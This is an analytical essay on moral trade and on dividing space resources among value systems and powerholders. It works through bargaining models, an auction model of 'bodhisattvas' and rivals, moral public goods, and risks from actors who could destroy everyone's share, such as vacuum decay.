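The essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) extends this idea to many layers and separates mundane values from exotic ones. Mundane values, such as raising children or going to weekend parties, concern nearby people and places and need only modest resources. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, always call for more resources and give the far future as much weight as the present.

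The essay divides the cosmos into ten levels, arranged as shells around the Earth. The innermost is today's world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. Shells further out have longer lives, material abundance, redesigned bodies and simulated worlds. The outermost may contain nobody, only matter arranged to satisfy some moral ideal as fully as possible. The author also considered dividing time, with mundane values getting the first million years and exotic values everything after that. But someone would then have to tell the people living on Earth that their allotted time had ended.

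A footnote in the essay gives an example in which one side holds mundane values and the other exotic ones. Let x be the exotic side's share of nearby resources and y its share of distant ones. The mundane side's score is 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) and the exotic side's is x + 100y, so the mundane side values nearby resources a hundred times as much as distant ones, and the exotic side does the reverse. If they split both regions evenly, each scores 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side everything distant, then x = 0 and y = 1, and each scores 100 out of a possible 101. Nash bargaining, the rule already discussed for a donor's moral theories, selects this second division.

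Forethought suggests that trade could produce such an arrangement even if one group were a small minority, and the essay's formulas support this. The last two rows of the table, which are not in the essay, start the exotic side with only 1% of each region.

| Division | Mundane side's score | Exotic side's score |
|---|---|---|
| Even split of both regions | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Division by distance | 100 | 100 |
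| Exotic side holds 1% of each region | 99.99 | 1.01 |
| Nash bargain from that starting point | 100.49 | 51.0 |

In the last row, the exotic side gives up its 1% of nearby resources and receives 51% of the distant ones. The mundane side gains very little, but it hardly wants what it gives up.

### Why the bargain works

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria, who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul, who cares most about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the result is well worth a small sacrifice. Even opponents can trade if they agree about something else. For example, a supporter of gun control and a defender of gun rights who each plan to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns could both give the money to Oxfam instead.

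The shells work the same way. Both formulas in the essay are linear, so all of the gain comes from the two sides caring about different regions. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

The formulas leave out a second difference, which is that common-sense people can have enough galaxies, while total utilitarians value every galaxy equally. Suppose, for illustration, that n galaxies give common-sense people n/(n + 0.01) of all the value they could get, so that one galaxy gives 99% of it. If each group begins with ten billion galaxies, the common-sense people already have almost 100% of their possible value, while the utilitarians have 50% of theirs. If the common-sense people keep only the Milky Way and give the utilitarians the rest, they lose about 1% and the utilitarians rise to nearly 100%. The common-sense people would need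 something in return, but a little would be enough.

Hedging between these views gives up almost nothing, unlike hedging between two linear views. Reserving the Milky Way for the common-sense view lowers the total-utilitarian score by one part in 20 billion, a negligible loss even to a convinced utilitarian, and raises the common-sense score by up to 0.99. If both scores run from 0 to 1 on a shared scale, the hedge is worthwhile for an observer who is unsure which view is right, as long as her credence in the common-sense view exceeds about one in 20 billion.

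Giving one view the Milky Way and another the distant galaxies works as a hedge only if the first view can get most of its possible value from a tiny share of the cosmos. If value is the square root of the share of resources, one galaxy out of 20 billion yields only 0.0007% of the possible value, and reaching 90% takes 81% of the cosmos.

Aliens could make the Milky Way a slightly larger share of humanity's resources. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which expanding alien civilisations would limit humanity to between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even at the low end, the Milky Way would be only one part in 100,000 of the total.

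### Fighting for everything

The gain from an agreement also depends on what would happen without one. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, compares an agreement with a winner-take-all race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

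Tomasik then imagines a compromise. The welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. They keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations. Tomasik guesses that both sides would consider this about 60% as good as victory, so each gets 60 for certain. Both sides gain because each can satisfy its most important concerns first.

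The compromise favours the side more likely to win a fight. With an invented curve of possible deals and odds of 80 to 20 in the ecologists' favour, Nash's rule gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik accepts that such bargains reflect power. This weakens them as a hedge, because an observer would want each view's share to depend on how likely the view is to be right, not on how likely its supporters are to win.

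Tomasik's argument is weaker for risk-neutral value systems. A risk-neutral group can treat a 40% chance of winning everything as equivalent to owning 40% of the cosmos. If it and its rival want the same resources for incompatible uses, an agreement only spares them the damage of a fight. They gain more if they want different things and can trade. Tomasik imagines one group that wants planets, for the iron and carbon to make paperclips, and another that wants stars, for the energy to run happy simulations.

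Risk-averse value systems do better with a guaranteed share than with a gamble. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, or five or ten as backups. Her chance of winning the whole cosmos is tiny, but almost any agreement that includes her would give her what she wants. Such an agreement can help even if only one party is risk-averse, just as an insurance company can profit from customers who are more risk-averse than it is.

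Some agents might prefer the gamble. Tomasik describes one for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. All the matter in reach, M, would be worth M² to this agent, and half of it only M²/4. A coin toss for everything has an expected value of M²/2, so the agent prefers it to a certain half. Two such agents could agree to toss the coin instead of fighting. Ord suggests a lottery for people who could achieve more by joining forces but cannot agree on whose project to join. But a lottery for the cosmos would leave one value system in charge of everything, so it would not hedge against moral error.

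### Which views a small share can satisfy

*No Easy Eutopia* classifies moral views to find out how many possible futures would be close to the best on each view. The same classification shows which views a single galaxy could nearly satisfy. It separates unbounded views, which set no upper limit on how good the universe can be, from bounded views, which do.

| Type of view | How value grows with humanity's resources | Would one galaxy be nearly enough? |
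|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, such as total utilitarianism | Linearly | No |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Almost linearly, if much value exists elsewhere | No |
| High ceiling on the difference humanity makes | Almost linearly | No |
| Low ceiling on that difference, goods and bads counted separately | Goods level off early | Only if almost nothing bad happens anywhere |
| Low ceiling on that difference, bads subtracted from goods first | Levels off early | Yes |

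Forethought excludes two other kinds of unbounded view because it considers them implausible. In the first, value grows faster than resources, so its adherents would accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. In the second, value grows without limit but ever more slowly as resources increase.

The second row of the table is the case from the square-root example, where value elsewhere in the universe, for instance in alien civilisations, makes a bounded view almost linear. If the curve n/(n + 0.01) applies to the whole universe, and the rest of it already contains 10,000 times as many flourishing galaxies as humanity could ever reach, the Milky Way adds only about one 20-billionth of what humanity could add. The bargain then fails, because people who hold such a view would want further galaxies just as steadily as total utilitarians do.

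Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, but according to leading theories the universe may be infinite. If it is, even very rare civilisations would be numerous.

The view in the fourth row puts a ceiling on the value of goods, then subtracts bads on a separate scale. Suppose one happy star system gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and an equal quantity of suffering counts equally against it. In a civilisation of 10^22 stars, one star system's worth of suffering then cancels more than half of the greatest possible good. Adherents of this view need very little for themselves, but they would care a great deal about what the utilitarians did in distant galaxies, so a deal with them would have to include conditions on how the utilitarians use their share.

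Only the view in the last row allows a simple division by distance, and Forethought doubts that view too. If bads are subtracted from goods before the ceiling applies, a future with millions of terrible galaxies and just enough good ones to balance them would be no better than extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would then make that future mostly great.

These doubts concern views about how good the universe is as a whole, but many people's values are not about that. *Stratified Utopia* describes its author imagining that the universe is ten times larger than expected and finding that the part of him that enjoys parties is completely indifferent. It also warns that people think about distant things abstractly and might want more if they faced a real decision about them. Religious people also care about particular places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges,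 and an equivalent site in another galaxy would not replace them.

It is easier to find people whom a small share would satisfy than to find a convincing impartial theory on which a small share is enough. This makes a peaceful bargain easier, since a bargain depends on what people want. For an observer worried about moral error, reserving the Milky Way for common-sense values takes few resources and hedges against the possibility that those values are right. If the right view is linear, most of the danger lies in choosing among rival linear views, and reserving one galaxy does nothing to reduce it.

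### When the bargain fails

Two linear views with different aims usually have little to exchange, because their adherents want the same galaxies. They might, however, find a hybrid good that serves both. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which could satisfy people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. If two such groups control equal shares of resources, both gain by pooling them to create a hybrid that each considers more than half as good as its own ideal. Forethought thinks such a hybrid is unlikely if the best use of resources is very specific on both views, since even small departures from it would lose most of the value.

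Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Annie and Bob, for example, both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than with the other.

People who are easily satisfied now may also stop being so once they are rich. Suppose someone would get 99 points from a comfortable life on Earth and one more point from owning all the distant galaxies, or part of a point for part of them. While she lacks the comfortable life, she would gladly sell her claim to the galaxies for it. Once she has it, only galaxies can add to her score. Forethought therefore warns that the same bargaining rule could give very different results now than after people have become enormously wealthy. Some may then want galaxies for reasons that aren't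 moral, such as collecting them or having more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival.

*Stratified Utopia* offers a partial answer about status. People who want to outrank one another compete over what is expensive, and nobody today shows off wealth by the total weight of their possessions. Nearby resources would be the expensive ones because they are scarce. The paper adds that a race for status leaves everyone worse off, which gives the competitors a reason to agree to stop.

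Agreement is hardest when each side regards the other's utopia as bad, though moderate dislike does not ruin the deal. In the essay's example, suppose each side also loses d points if the other holds all of the region that the other prefers, and proportionally fewer if the other holds less of it. Both then score 50.5 − d/2 with an even split and 100 − d with division by distance, so division is better until d reaches 99. Beyond 100, both would prefer an empty cosmos to division. Forethought notes that some environmentalists and some people focused on suffering might consider any wide settlement of space a catastrophe. Total utilitarians would see an untouched cosmos as an enormous waste, so division by distance does not help the two sides agree.

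Tomasik, who has serious reservations about space colonisation, would let others pursue it if they maintained safeguards against suffering. He also warns that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred tends to harden their refusal, although they are more willing to exchange it for something else sacred.

### How likely is it?

*Stratified Utopia* estimates the chance of such a future at about 5%. Its author reaches the figure by multiplying four probabilities:

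- 75% that resources go to whichever values care most about them
- 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens
- 45% that they still want different resources by then
- 30% that the division lasts

He calls this a naive multiplication and says he could easily change his mind. The multiplication is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If the division did not have to last, the chance would be about 17%.

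The first figure relies on the claim that markets, negotiation, an autocrat with mixed values and even war would all lead to the same division. In a war, the author expects each side to spend its strength on the region it cares about most. One commenter on the essay expected a real war to end with one side taking everything, and also complained that the essay started from an appealing future and worked back to arguments for it. The author replied that this was a fair criticism and put the probability at 5 to 10%.

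The same commenter objected that some people's utopias are incompatible. One person may see nature as full of suffering, while another thinks life in a fully managed environment would be torture. The author replied that people who see nature this way usually care about the total amount of suffering, and so care much more about distant galaxies than about Earth. He had no good answer for someone who wanted only to end suffering on Earth, but thought such people were rare. He thought disputed holy sites were a more common problem. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. The commenter was not persuaded and thought the proposed future would waste more than 90% of the universe's possible value.

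Another commenter asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth. The author thought this was a plausible result of bargaining, unless their neighbours did not mind. He also imagined that each person could stay on Earth as a traditional human while millions of their copies lived differently in space.

Ord's two problems of trust apply here too. One is factual trust, or confidence that the other side is keeping its promise. Tomasik calculates that representatives sent by radio from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across, would need 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and news of the decision would take as long to return. Inspectors could travel the same way, but cheaters could destroy them. Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable.

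Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would have behaved differently without the deal. Utilitarians might end up paying common-sense people to leave alone galaxies that those people never meant to settle. Ord worries that someone who thinks animals do not matter might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Similarly, a group could claim galaxies it had no use for in order to sell them.

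Tomasik concludes that an agreement would be easiest to reach before the first probes leave. The parties could assign different regions to different groups, or load every probe with the same compromise so that nobody could gain by settling more than a fair share. Division by distance requires separate regions, so it lacks that safeguard against cheating. Either plan would also need digital minds to keep their goals unchanged for billions of years, which Tomasik thinks would be very hard to achieve.

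## Distant galaxies divided among thousands of powerholders

When two groups divide space by distance, most of the future depends on whether the group that takes the distant galaxies has the right values. If thousands of people have a say, at least one of them is more likely to have the right values, and she might not need much wealth to make a large difference. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this idea. The essay, published on 14 April 2026 under the organisation's name alone, credits the model to MacAskill. It responds to the worry that advanced AI could leave power in few hands, perhaps through a coup or because automation enriches the owners of capital.

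### The auction

The model has three kinds of powerholder. Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist figures who work for the good of all beings, want to use as much of the universe as they can get to pursue the correct values. Rivals also want vast resources, but for an incompatible goal, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Easygoers want a good life in the Milky Way and don't care much about the rest of the universe. Easygoers greatly outnumber the other two.

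Now suppose an auction allocates all the resources in space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, so distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals buy them all. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with the same average wealth, the bodhisattvas get B/(R + B) of the distant galaxies. In the model, that fraction is also the share of the best possible value that the future achieves. With one bodhisattva and two rivals among 10,000 powerholders, the future would achieve a third of the best possible value.

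The auction matters more than the number of owners. If each powerholder had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva, and they split the cosmos equally and never traded, the bodhisattvas' expected share would be 1 in 10,000 no matter how many powerholders there were. Having more owners helps only because the easygoers trade away galaxies they hardly want.

Let q be the probability that a powerholder is a rival, and suppose that each person's type is independent of everyone else's. The expected value then follows in two steps:

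1. Nobody wants the distant galaxies if all N powerholders are easygoers, which has probability (1 − p − q)^N.
2. If anyone does want them, each buyer is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q). The bodhisattvas' average share is therefore p/(p + q), however many buyers there are.

Multiplying the probability of at least one buyer by the average share gives an expected value of p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]. The table uses the essay's example rates of 1 in 10,000 for both bodhisattvas and rivals.

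| Powerholders | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

When there are few powerholders, the expected value is close to pN, because each new one adds another chance of a bodhisattva and there probably isn't a rival. Here 1/(p + q) is 5,000. Once N is several times that, the expected value levels off at p/(p + q), and adding more powerholders only reduces the spread of outcomes.

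Outcomes vary most at intermediate numbers of powerholders. With 10,000 powerholders, there are on average only two buyers. There is a 37% chance that none is a bodhisattva, in which case the future is worth nothing, and a 23% chance that bodhisattvas are the only buyers and take everything. With 100,000 powerholders, the chance of having no bodhisattva is about 1 in 22,000. A risk-neutral evaluator would give up very little to have more powerholders than that, and a risk-averse one would give up more.

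### How common bodhisattvas might be

The essay estimates p by multiplying three guesses about people alive today. Between 0.1% and 50% are committed strongly enough to doing the most good with most of their resources. Of those, 10% to 50% would reflect on their values in the right way, and of those, 1% to 100% have the right moral intuitions to start from. The product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 4.

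Nobody has measured any of these figures, and the third is especially hard to guess. The author defines the correct moral system as the one he or she would endorse on reflection. If there are no moral facts, the third figure depends on how many other people would endorse the same system on reflection, and that may be very few.

Uncertainty about p makes the benefit grow roughly logarithmically with the number of powerholders, as Forethought reports. Suppose that p and q are equal, and that their common value is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between 1 in a million and 1 in 4. The expected value is then 0.02 with one powerholder, 0.18 with a hundred, 0.37 with 10,000 and 0.50 with a million. Beyond ten powerholders, each tenfold increase adds roughly 0.09 until the last step or two, which add less. The gains continue to about a million powerholders because the lowest value guessed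 for p is 1 in a million. If bodhisattvas were never rarer than 1 in 1,000, a few thousand powerholders would do almost as well as a million.

The result also depends on rivals being about as rare as bodhisattvas. Forethought considers this plausible because both can use vast resources and both care what happens in distant places and times. But if bodhisattvas are 1 in a million and rivals 1 in 1,000, the expected value levels off at 0.001 after a few thousand powerholders. Having many powerholders makes it almost certain that some will have the right values, but it doesn't stop rivals from outbidding them.

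### What concentration does to the odds

Before Forethought published the model, its central idea came up in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing the most good. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had introduced their argument that moral trade might save much of the future's value.

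A commenter called OscarD agreed that the right view is more likely to be missing when few people hold power, but questioned the reasoning. A small group drawn at random is more likely to contain nobody with the right values, but also more likely to contain an unusually large proportion of such people. The average proportion is the same, and only the variance increases. OscarD added that higher variance lowers the expected value if 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as 1%.

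Suppose that 1% of a large population has the right values. If everyone shares power equally, people with the right values are certain to hold 1% of it. If ten people drawn at random share it, there is a 90% chance that none of them has the right values and a 10% chance that those who do hold a tenth of the power or more. When value is linear in power, both arrangements have the same expected value. When value equals the square root of the share of power, the expected value is 0.10 if everyone shares power and 0.03 if ten people do. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he and Moorhouse had intended.

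Trade can create diminishing returns to power even when the correct moral view values galaxies linearly. In the auction with one rival, the first bodhisattva raises the value from 0 to 0.5, and a second raises it only to 0.67. The portfolio argument relied on either diminishing returns in the moral view or risk aversion, and here the easygoers' willingness to sell partly substitutes for either assumption.

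This has a limit, because a random draw changes the number of rivals too. Cutting a million powerholders to 100,000 might leave fewer bodhisattvas than expected, but it could just as easily leave fewer rivals, so the expected value stays at 0.5. Concentration lowers it only when the group becomes so small that it may contain no buyers.

Moorhouse agreed with OscarD but added that reasonable views with diminishing returns in good things tend to be more sensitive to bad things. Someone with such a view might also think that there are particular ways to create a great deal of disvalue, in which case the expected quantity of bad things could grow with the number of actors. If each powerholder had a one-in-a-million chance of doing enough harm to cancel the best possible future, the expected loss would be 1% of that future's value with 10,000 powerholders and 100% with a million. The benefit of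 adding powerholders would have levelled off well before a million.

Moorhouse's worry applies mainly to harms that need few resources. The extreme case is someone who can ruin everyone's share. If harm is instead proportional to the resources behind it, a million powerholders with a millionth of the cosmos each do no more expected harm than ten with a tenth each.

He also suggested that having more actors might be better even for someone whose view is linear, because each actor would have more possible trading partners. He said he hadn't thought this through, but another Forethought article has since developed a version of the idea.

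### Goods that everyone values a little

The auction achieves little if many powerholders want distant galaxies for themselves. If 1 in 10 is such a rival and 1 in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the expected value cannot exceed about 0.001. The rivals might still all care slightly about the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, explores what could follow if they do.

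In one thought experiment, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each values this shared good a thousandth as much as simulations of herself, and cares almost nothing for simulations of other people. Acting alone, each simulates herself. If they all agree to produce the shared good, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gains a million galaxies of the shared good, which makes her a thousand times better off by her own standards.

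The shared good is a moral public good, meaning that many people want it to exist for moral reasons and benefit whether or not they paid for it. Suppose that each person's utility is x + my, where x is her spending on her own projects, y is everyone's total spending on the shared good, and m is the weight she gives it. If all N people move one unit of spending to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains mN, so the deal is worthwhile if N is at least 1/m.

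Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, a thousand powerholders would be enough in half of cases, and a million would be enough in all of them. The essay argues that m is unlikely to be much smaller, since such a faint preference would be hard to distinguish from no preference. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor consider even a ratio of a few billion to one somewhat plausible, in which case power might need to be spread over billions of people.

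In the second example, ten billion people have $100 trillion in total. Each person has basic needs, and spending on them has steeply diminishing returns. Each also values a dollar spent on her own simulations five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
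| Ten billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

In the last row, each dollar that a person agrees to give brings ten billion dollars to the shared good, so it is worth twice as much to her as a dollar spent on simulations. These people are no less selfish than the dictator. The outcome differs only because of how many of them there are and whether they can act together.

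Powerholders would find it hard to act together. In the first example, a person who breaks the agreement gains a galaxy of simulations and loses only a thousandth as much from the shared good. Nobody can exclude her from the benefit, since all she wants is for the good to exist. The authors hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts work, but found the problem surprisingly hard to escape. People might even alter themselves to stop valuing the good and so avoid contributing. Governments have usually solved such problems with taxes, so the authors favour spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for the goods they vote for. Millions of independent owners would do no better than the outcome in the middle row of the table.

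People may also prefer a smaller coalition. One example is a nationalist who values his nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the global good. With a billion fellow nationalists among ten billion people, the national deal is worth ten times as much to him as the global one. Adding powerholders can therefore move money towards narrower goods. *The value of moral diversity* tries to illustrate this with people who value national glory at 0.8 and universal bliss at 0.11, relative to copies of themselves. Ten people from ten nations would choose bliss, since 10 × 0.11 is more than 1. Twenty people, two from each nation, should still choose bliss, although the essay says they would choose glory. They value the deal for bliss at 2.2 and the deal for glory at 1.6. They would choose glory only in a smaller group, such as twelve people from six nations, where the deal for bliss is worth 1.32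 and the deal for glory is still worth 1.6.

Spreading power can even backfire. Suppose a dictator controls a million galaxies, wants one for herself, and has no use for a second. She would give the other 999,999 to any shared good she valued at all. If a million people with the same tastes had one galaxy each, they would keep them all, and the shared good would get nothing unless they could coordinate. Coordination may also have no effect on people who spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on moral causes whatever the price. The authors say people give in a similar way now, since donors rarely increase their giving much when they learn that charities achieve more than they thought.

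The number of powerholders would matter less if they accepted evidential cooperation in large worlds. On this view, a person's choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose, even if they can never communicate. A dictator who reasoned this way might fund a shared good alone, expecting a vast number of distant counterparts to do the same. This reasoning relies on a disputed theory of rational choice.

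The value of the deal depends on what people agree on. They might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than simulating themselves, or to leave large parts of space as nature reserves. MacAskill and his co-authors don't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. If there are moral facts, many people may care a little about the best use of resources, but humans may also favour minds like their own even when other minds could flourish more. A moral public good therefore hedges against errors peculiar to individuals, but not against errors that most of them share.

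### Arguing with equals

Powerholders could also change one another's minds, which both models so far leave out. A sole ruler may hear only from people who depend on him, whereas equals can press their objections. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from moving from one powerholder to between 10 and 100, or from one ideologically uniform group to several. The benefit depends on powerholders mixing with one another rather than retreating to their own friends and flattering AI systems.

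Having more powerholders might help in finding rare ideas. Philosophers already make this argument about ordinary societies. In Nguyen and Bailey (2025), an outline of a paper in progress on the division of moral labour, Nguyen suggests that a society is more likely to reach the correct moral outcome if its members have different moral temperaments. Eric Schwitzgebel, discussing their work in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), notes that most unusual moral visions will be mistaken but that a few may prove to be advances, as the vision of the first slavery abolitionists did.

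In Forethought's version, champions are powerholders who develop the strongest case for a rare value system and try to persuade the others. For example, most people may care mainly about consciousness and have missed another kind of good that they would value if someone showed it to them. People without power could make the case too, but they might lack the resources to work it out, or powerholders might not take them seriously.

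A value system doesn't need a champion among the powerholders if one of them asks superintelligent AI to develop every known value system and invent millions more. Forethought calls such a powerholder a superreflector and guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 powerholders would be one. At the higher rate, a group of ten powerholders has a 65% chance of including at least one superreflector. At the lower rate, a group of 1,000 has only a 10% chance and a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. The benefit of adding powerholders to find a superreflector therefore tails off beyond about 10,000, whereas the auction's returns end at about a million.

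*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues the opposite, that a single ruler might reflect better than a crowd of rivals. It claims that historical rulers behaved badly largely because they feared losing power, needed other people's labour and received bad information. A ruler with an obedient and honest artificial superintelligence (ASI), it argues, would face none of these pressures and could spend centuries listening to criticism in safety. The paper estimates a 90 to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome, and a 1 to 10% chance that someone truly horrible takes control. It accepts that there is no direct evidence for this, since nobody has ever held such power.

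That argument sets a lower standard than Forethought's. By its standard, a future is good if the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of it. Such a future could still fall far short of the best. In the auction model, a lone ruler does better than a million powerholders with equal numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals only if he has more than a 50% chance of finding and acting on the correct values. If security and good advice improve people that much, they would probably also improve many secure powerholders. The stronger part of the argument is that many powerholders might not be secure. Amélie Rorty, in *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* (2009), also thinks we live better among people whose values differ from ours, but warns that unchecked diversity can lead to chaos and conflict.

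### Testing the assumptions

The auction figures assume that each powerholder's values are drawn independently. *The value of moral diversity* assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly selected living people, and accepts that this is especially doubtful for a small group that seizes power together. If 10,000 powerholders consisted of 100 groups, each with identical values within the group, there would be only 100 draws, and the expected value would be 0.01 instead of 0.43. The draws may also be biased, because, as OscarD pointed out, people who seek power probably have worse values on average. If rivals are ten times as common as bodhisattvas among powerholders, the expected value can't exceed 0.09.

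The expected value stays the same if some powerholders are far richer than others, provided that wealth is unrelated to values. But if one buyer has nearly all the money, she gets almost all the distant galaxies, and the future is again close to all or nothing, even with a million powerholders. The expected value falls if rivals tend to be richer. At the table's rates, if rivals are on average ten times as rich as bodhisattvas, a million powerholders yield an expected value of about 0.09 instead of 0.50. A lone bodhisattva without rivals gets everything, whatever her wealth.

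The easygoers also have to stay easygoing, but once they are rich, galaxies might be the only thing left for them to want. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that billionaires give barely a larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people generous. The easygoers could also forbid what the bodhisattvas want to do with the galaxies they buy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which might ban the best goods money can buy if only pleasure has value.

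If the correct view has diminishing returns, the case for more powerholders is stronger. With the table's rates and linear value, going from 10,000 to 100,000 powerholders raises the expected value from 0.43 to 0.50. If value is the square root of the bodhisattvas' share, it rises from 0.51 to 0.70, because avoiding a very small share matters more. But if a single galaxy could nearly satisfy the correct view, the easygoers may already achieve most of the possible value at home, and the auction for distant galaxies matters much less.

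The model also assumes that one view is correct and assigns no value to the others. An observer who doesn't know which view is correct can apply the model to each candidate. Suppose there are ten incompatible linear views, each equally common among powerholders. Whichever view is correct, its supporters are outnumbered nine to one, so the expected value levels off at 0.1. Equal shares among the ten views would guarantee the same value, and adding powerholders cannot improve on it.

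If some views have more supporters than others, the auction gives them larger shares, whatever an observer thinks of their merits. For the observer with 60% credence in A and 40% in B, suppose both views are linear and B has ten times as many supporters as A. In a large population, A gets about 9% of the distant galaxies and B gets 91%. The expected value is then 0.42, compared with 0.52 if the shares matched her credences and 0.60 if A got everything.

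## One included actor who can destroy everyone's share

The auction for distant galaxies assumes that an owner with bad values can waste only the galaxies she buys. A destroyer is a powerholder able and willing to ruin everyone's share. If destroyers are possible, giving one more person a say might improve the future a little, but that person might also destroy it.

An actor who can destroy everyone's share puts the whole division at risk, however small its own share. By contrast, a shareholder whose company fails loses only what she paid for its shares and keeps her other holdings. The portfolio argument treats a small share for a doubtful value system like a small stake in a doubtful company, as a small risk. Suppose an observer gives a thousandth of the cosmos to a view she considers 1% likely to be right. With linear value, that share adds at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, to her expected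 score. If the rest of her division has an expected score of 0.52, as the 60/40 split did, then a chance of one in 52,000 that the new view's adherents destroy everything cancels the gain.

Giving the dangerous actor a smaller share doesn't solve the problem. A share a tenth of the size is worth a tenth as much, but the danger stays the same if destroying everyone's share takes few resources.

### How small chances add up

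If each of N powerholders independently has a chance d of being a destroyer, the chance of at least one destroyer is 1 − (1 − d)^N. When N is much smaller than 1/d, this is close to dN, so doubling the number of powerholders roughly doubles the risk. If d is one in a million, the chance is 1% for 10,000 powerholders, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million.

Risk can also accumulate over time. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that many independent civilisations, given long enough, will almost inevitably cause a disaster that destroys them all. If a thousand civilisations each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing one, the chance of at least one such disaster over a billion years would be above 99.99%.

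That conclusion depends on the chance staying the same. Toby Ord, commenting on JordanStone's post, wrote that indefinite survival requires the risk per century to keep falling by some constant fraction. A risk that starts at 1% and halves every century adds up to about 2% over all time. But settlement makes this harder, because a galaxy with 100 billion settled star systems faces 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total at 1%, each system's risk would have to be about one in ten trillion per century.

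Ord also built a model in which settling more planets first lowers the risk of human extinction and then raises it. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so humanity ends only if every planet fails in the same century or one of them destroys all the others. The risk per century is about 10% with one planet and 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at about seven in a million, and rises to 63% with a million planets. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but any model of this kind has some number of planets that minimises the risk.

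He doubted that adding people increases risk the way adding star systems does, because a well-governed star system can restrain its most irresponsible citizen. If he is right, N should count independently governed groups. Ten value systems that each governed a region well would create ten chances of disaster, compared with a million if the resources were auctioned to a million independent owners.

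### What a destroyer could do

Forethought describes two ways one actor might ruin the future for everyone. One is to start a race to settle space. People it calls "locusts" might value expanding as fast as possible for its own sake. Others would then have to spend resources on speed or lose the galaxies, and the result would be extremely wasteful by most people's standards.

The other is vacuum decay. Physicists suspect that empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* explains that a change in the Higgs field, which fills all of space, could create a bubble that grows at almost the speed of light. Matter as we know it could not exist inside. By physicists' best estimates, such an event is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. According to *Vacuum Decay*, a summary of an expert survey, even the largest supernovae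 come nowhere near triggering it, but extremely advanced technology conceivably could. It would release far more energy than it takes to start.

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of experts on whether this is possible. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on JordanStone's post, noted that the respondents thought it much less likely that technology could trigger the decay than that the vacuum is unstable in this way. JordanStone had put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%, reasoning that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden disagreed. Physics can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

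Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, is even more sceptical. He calls the instability of the vacuum pure speculation, and calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. The calculation counts against weapons whose users must supply all the energy, but not against vacuum decay, which would release its own.

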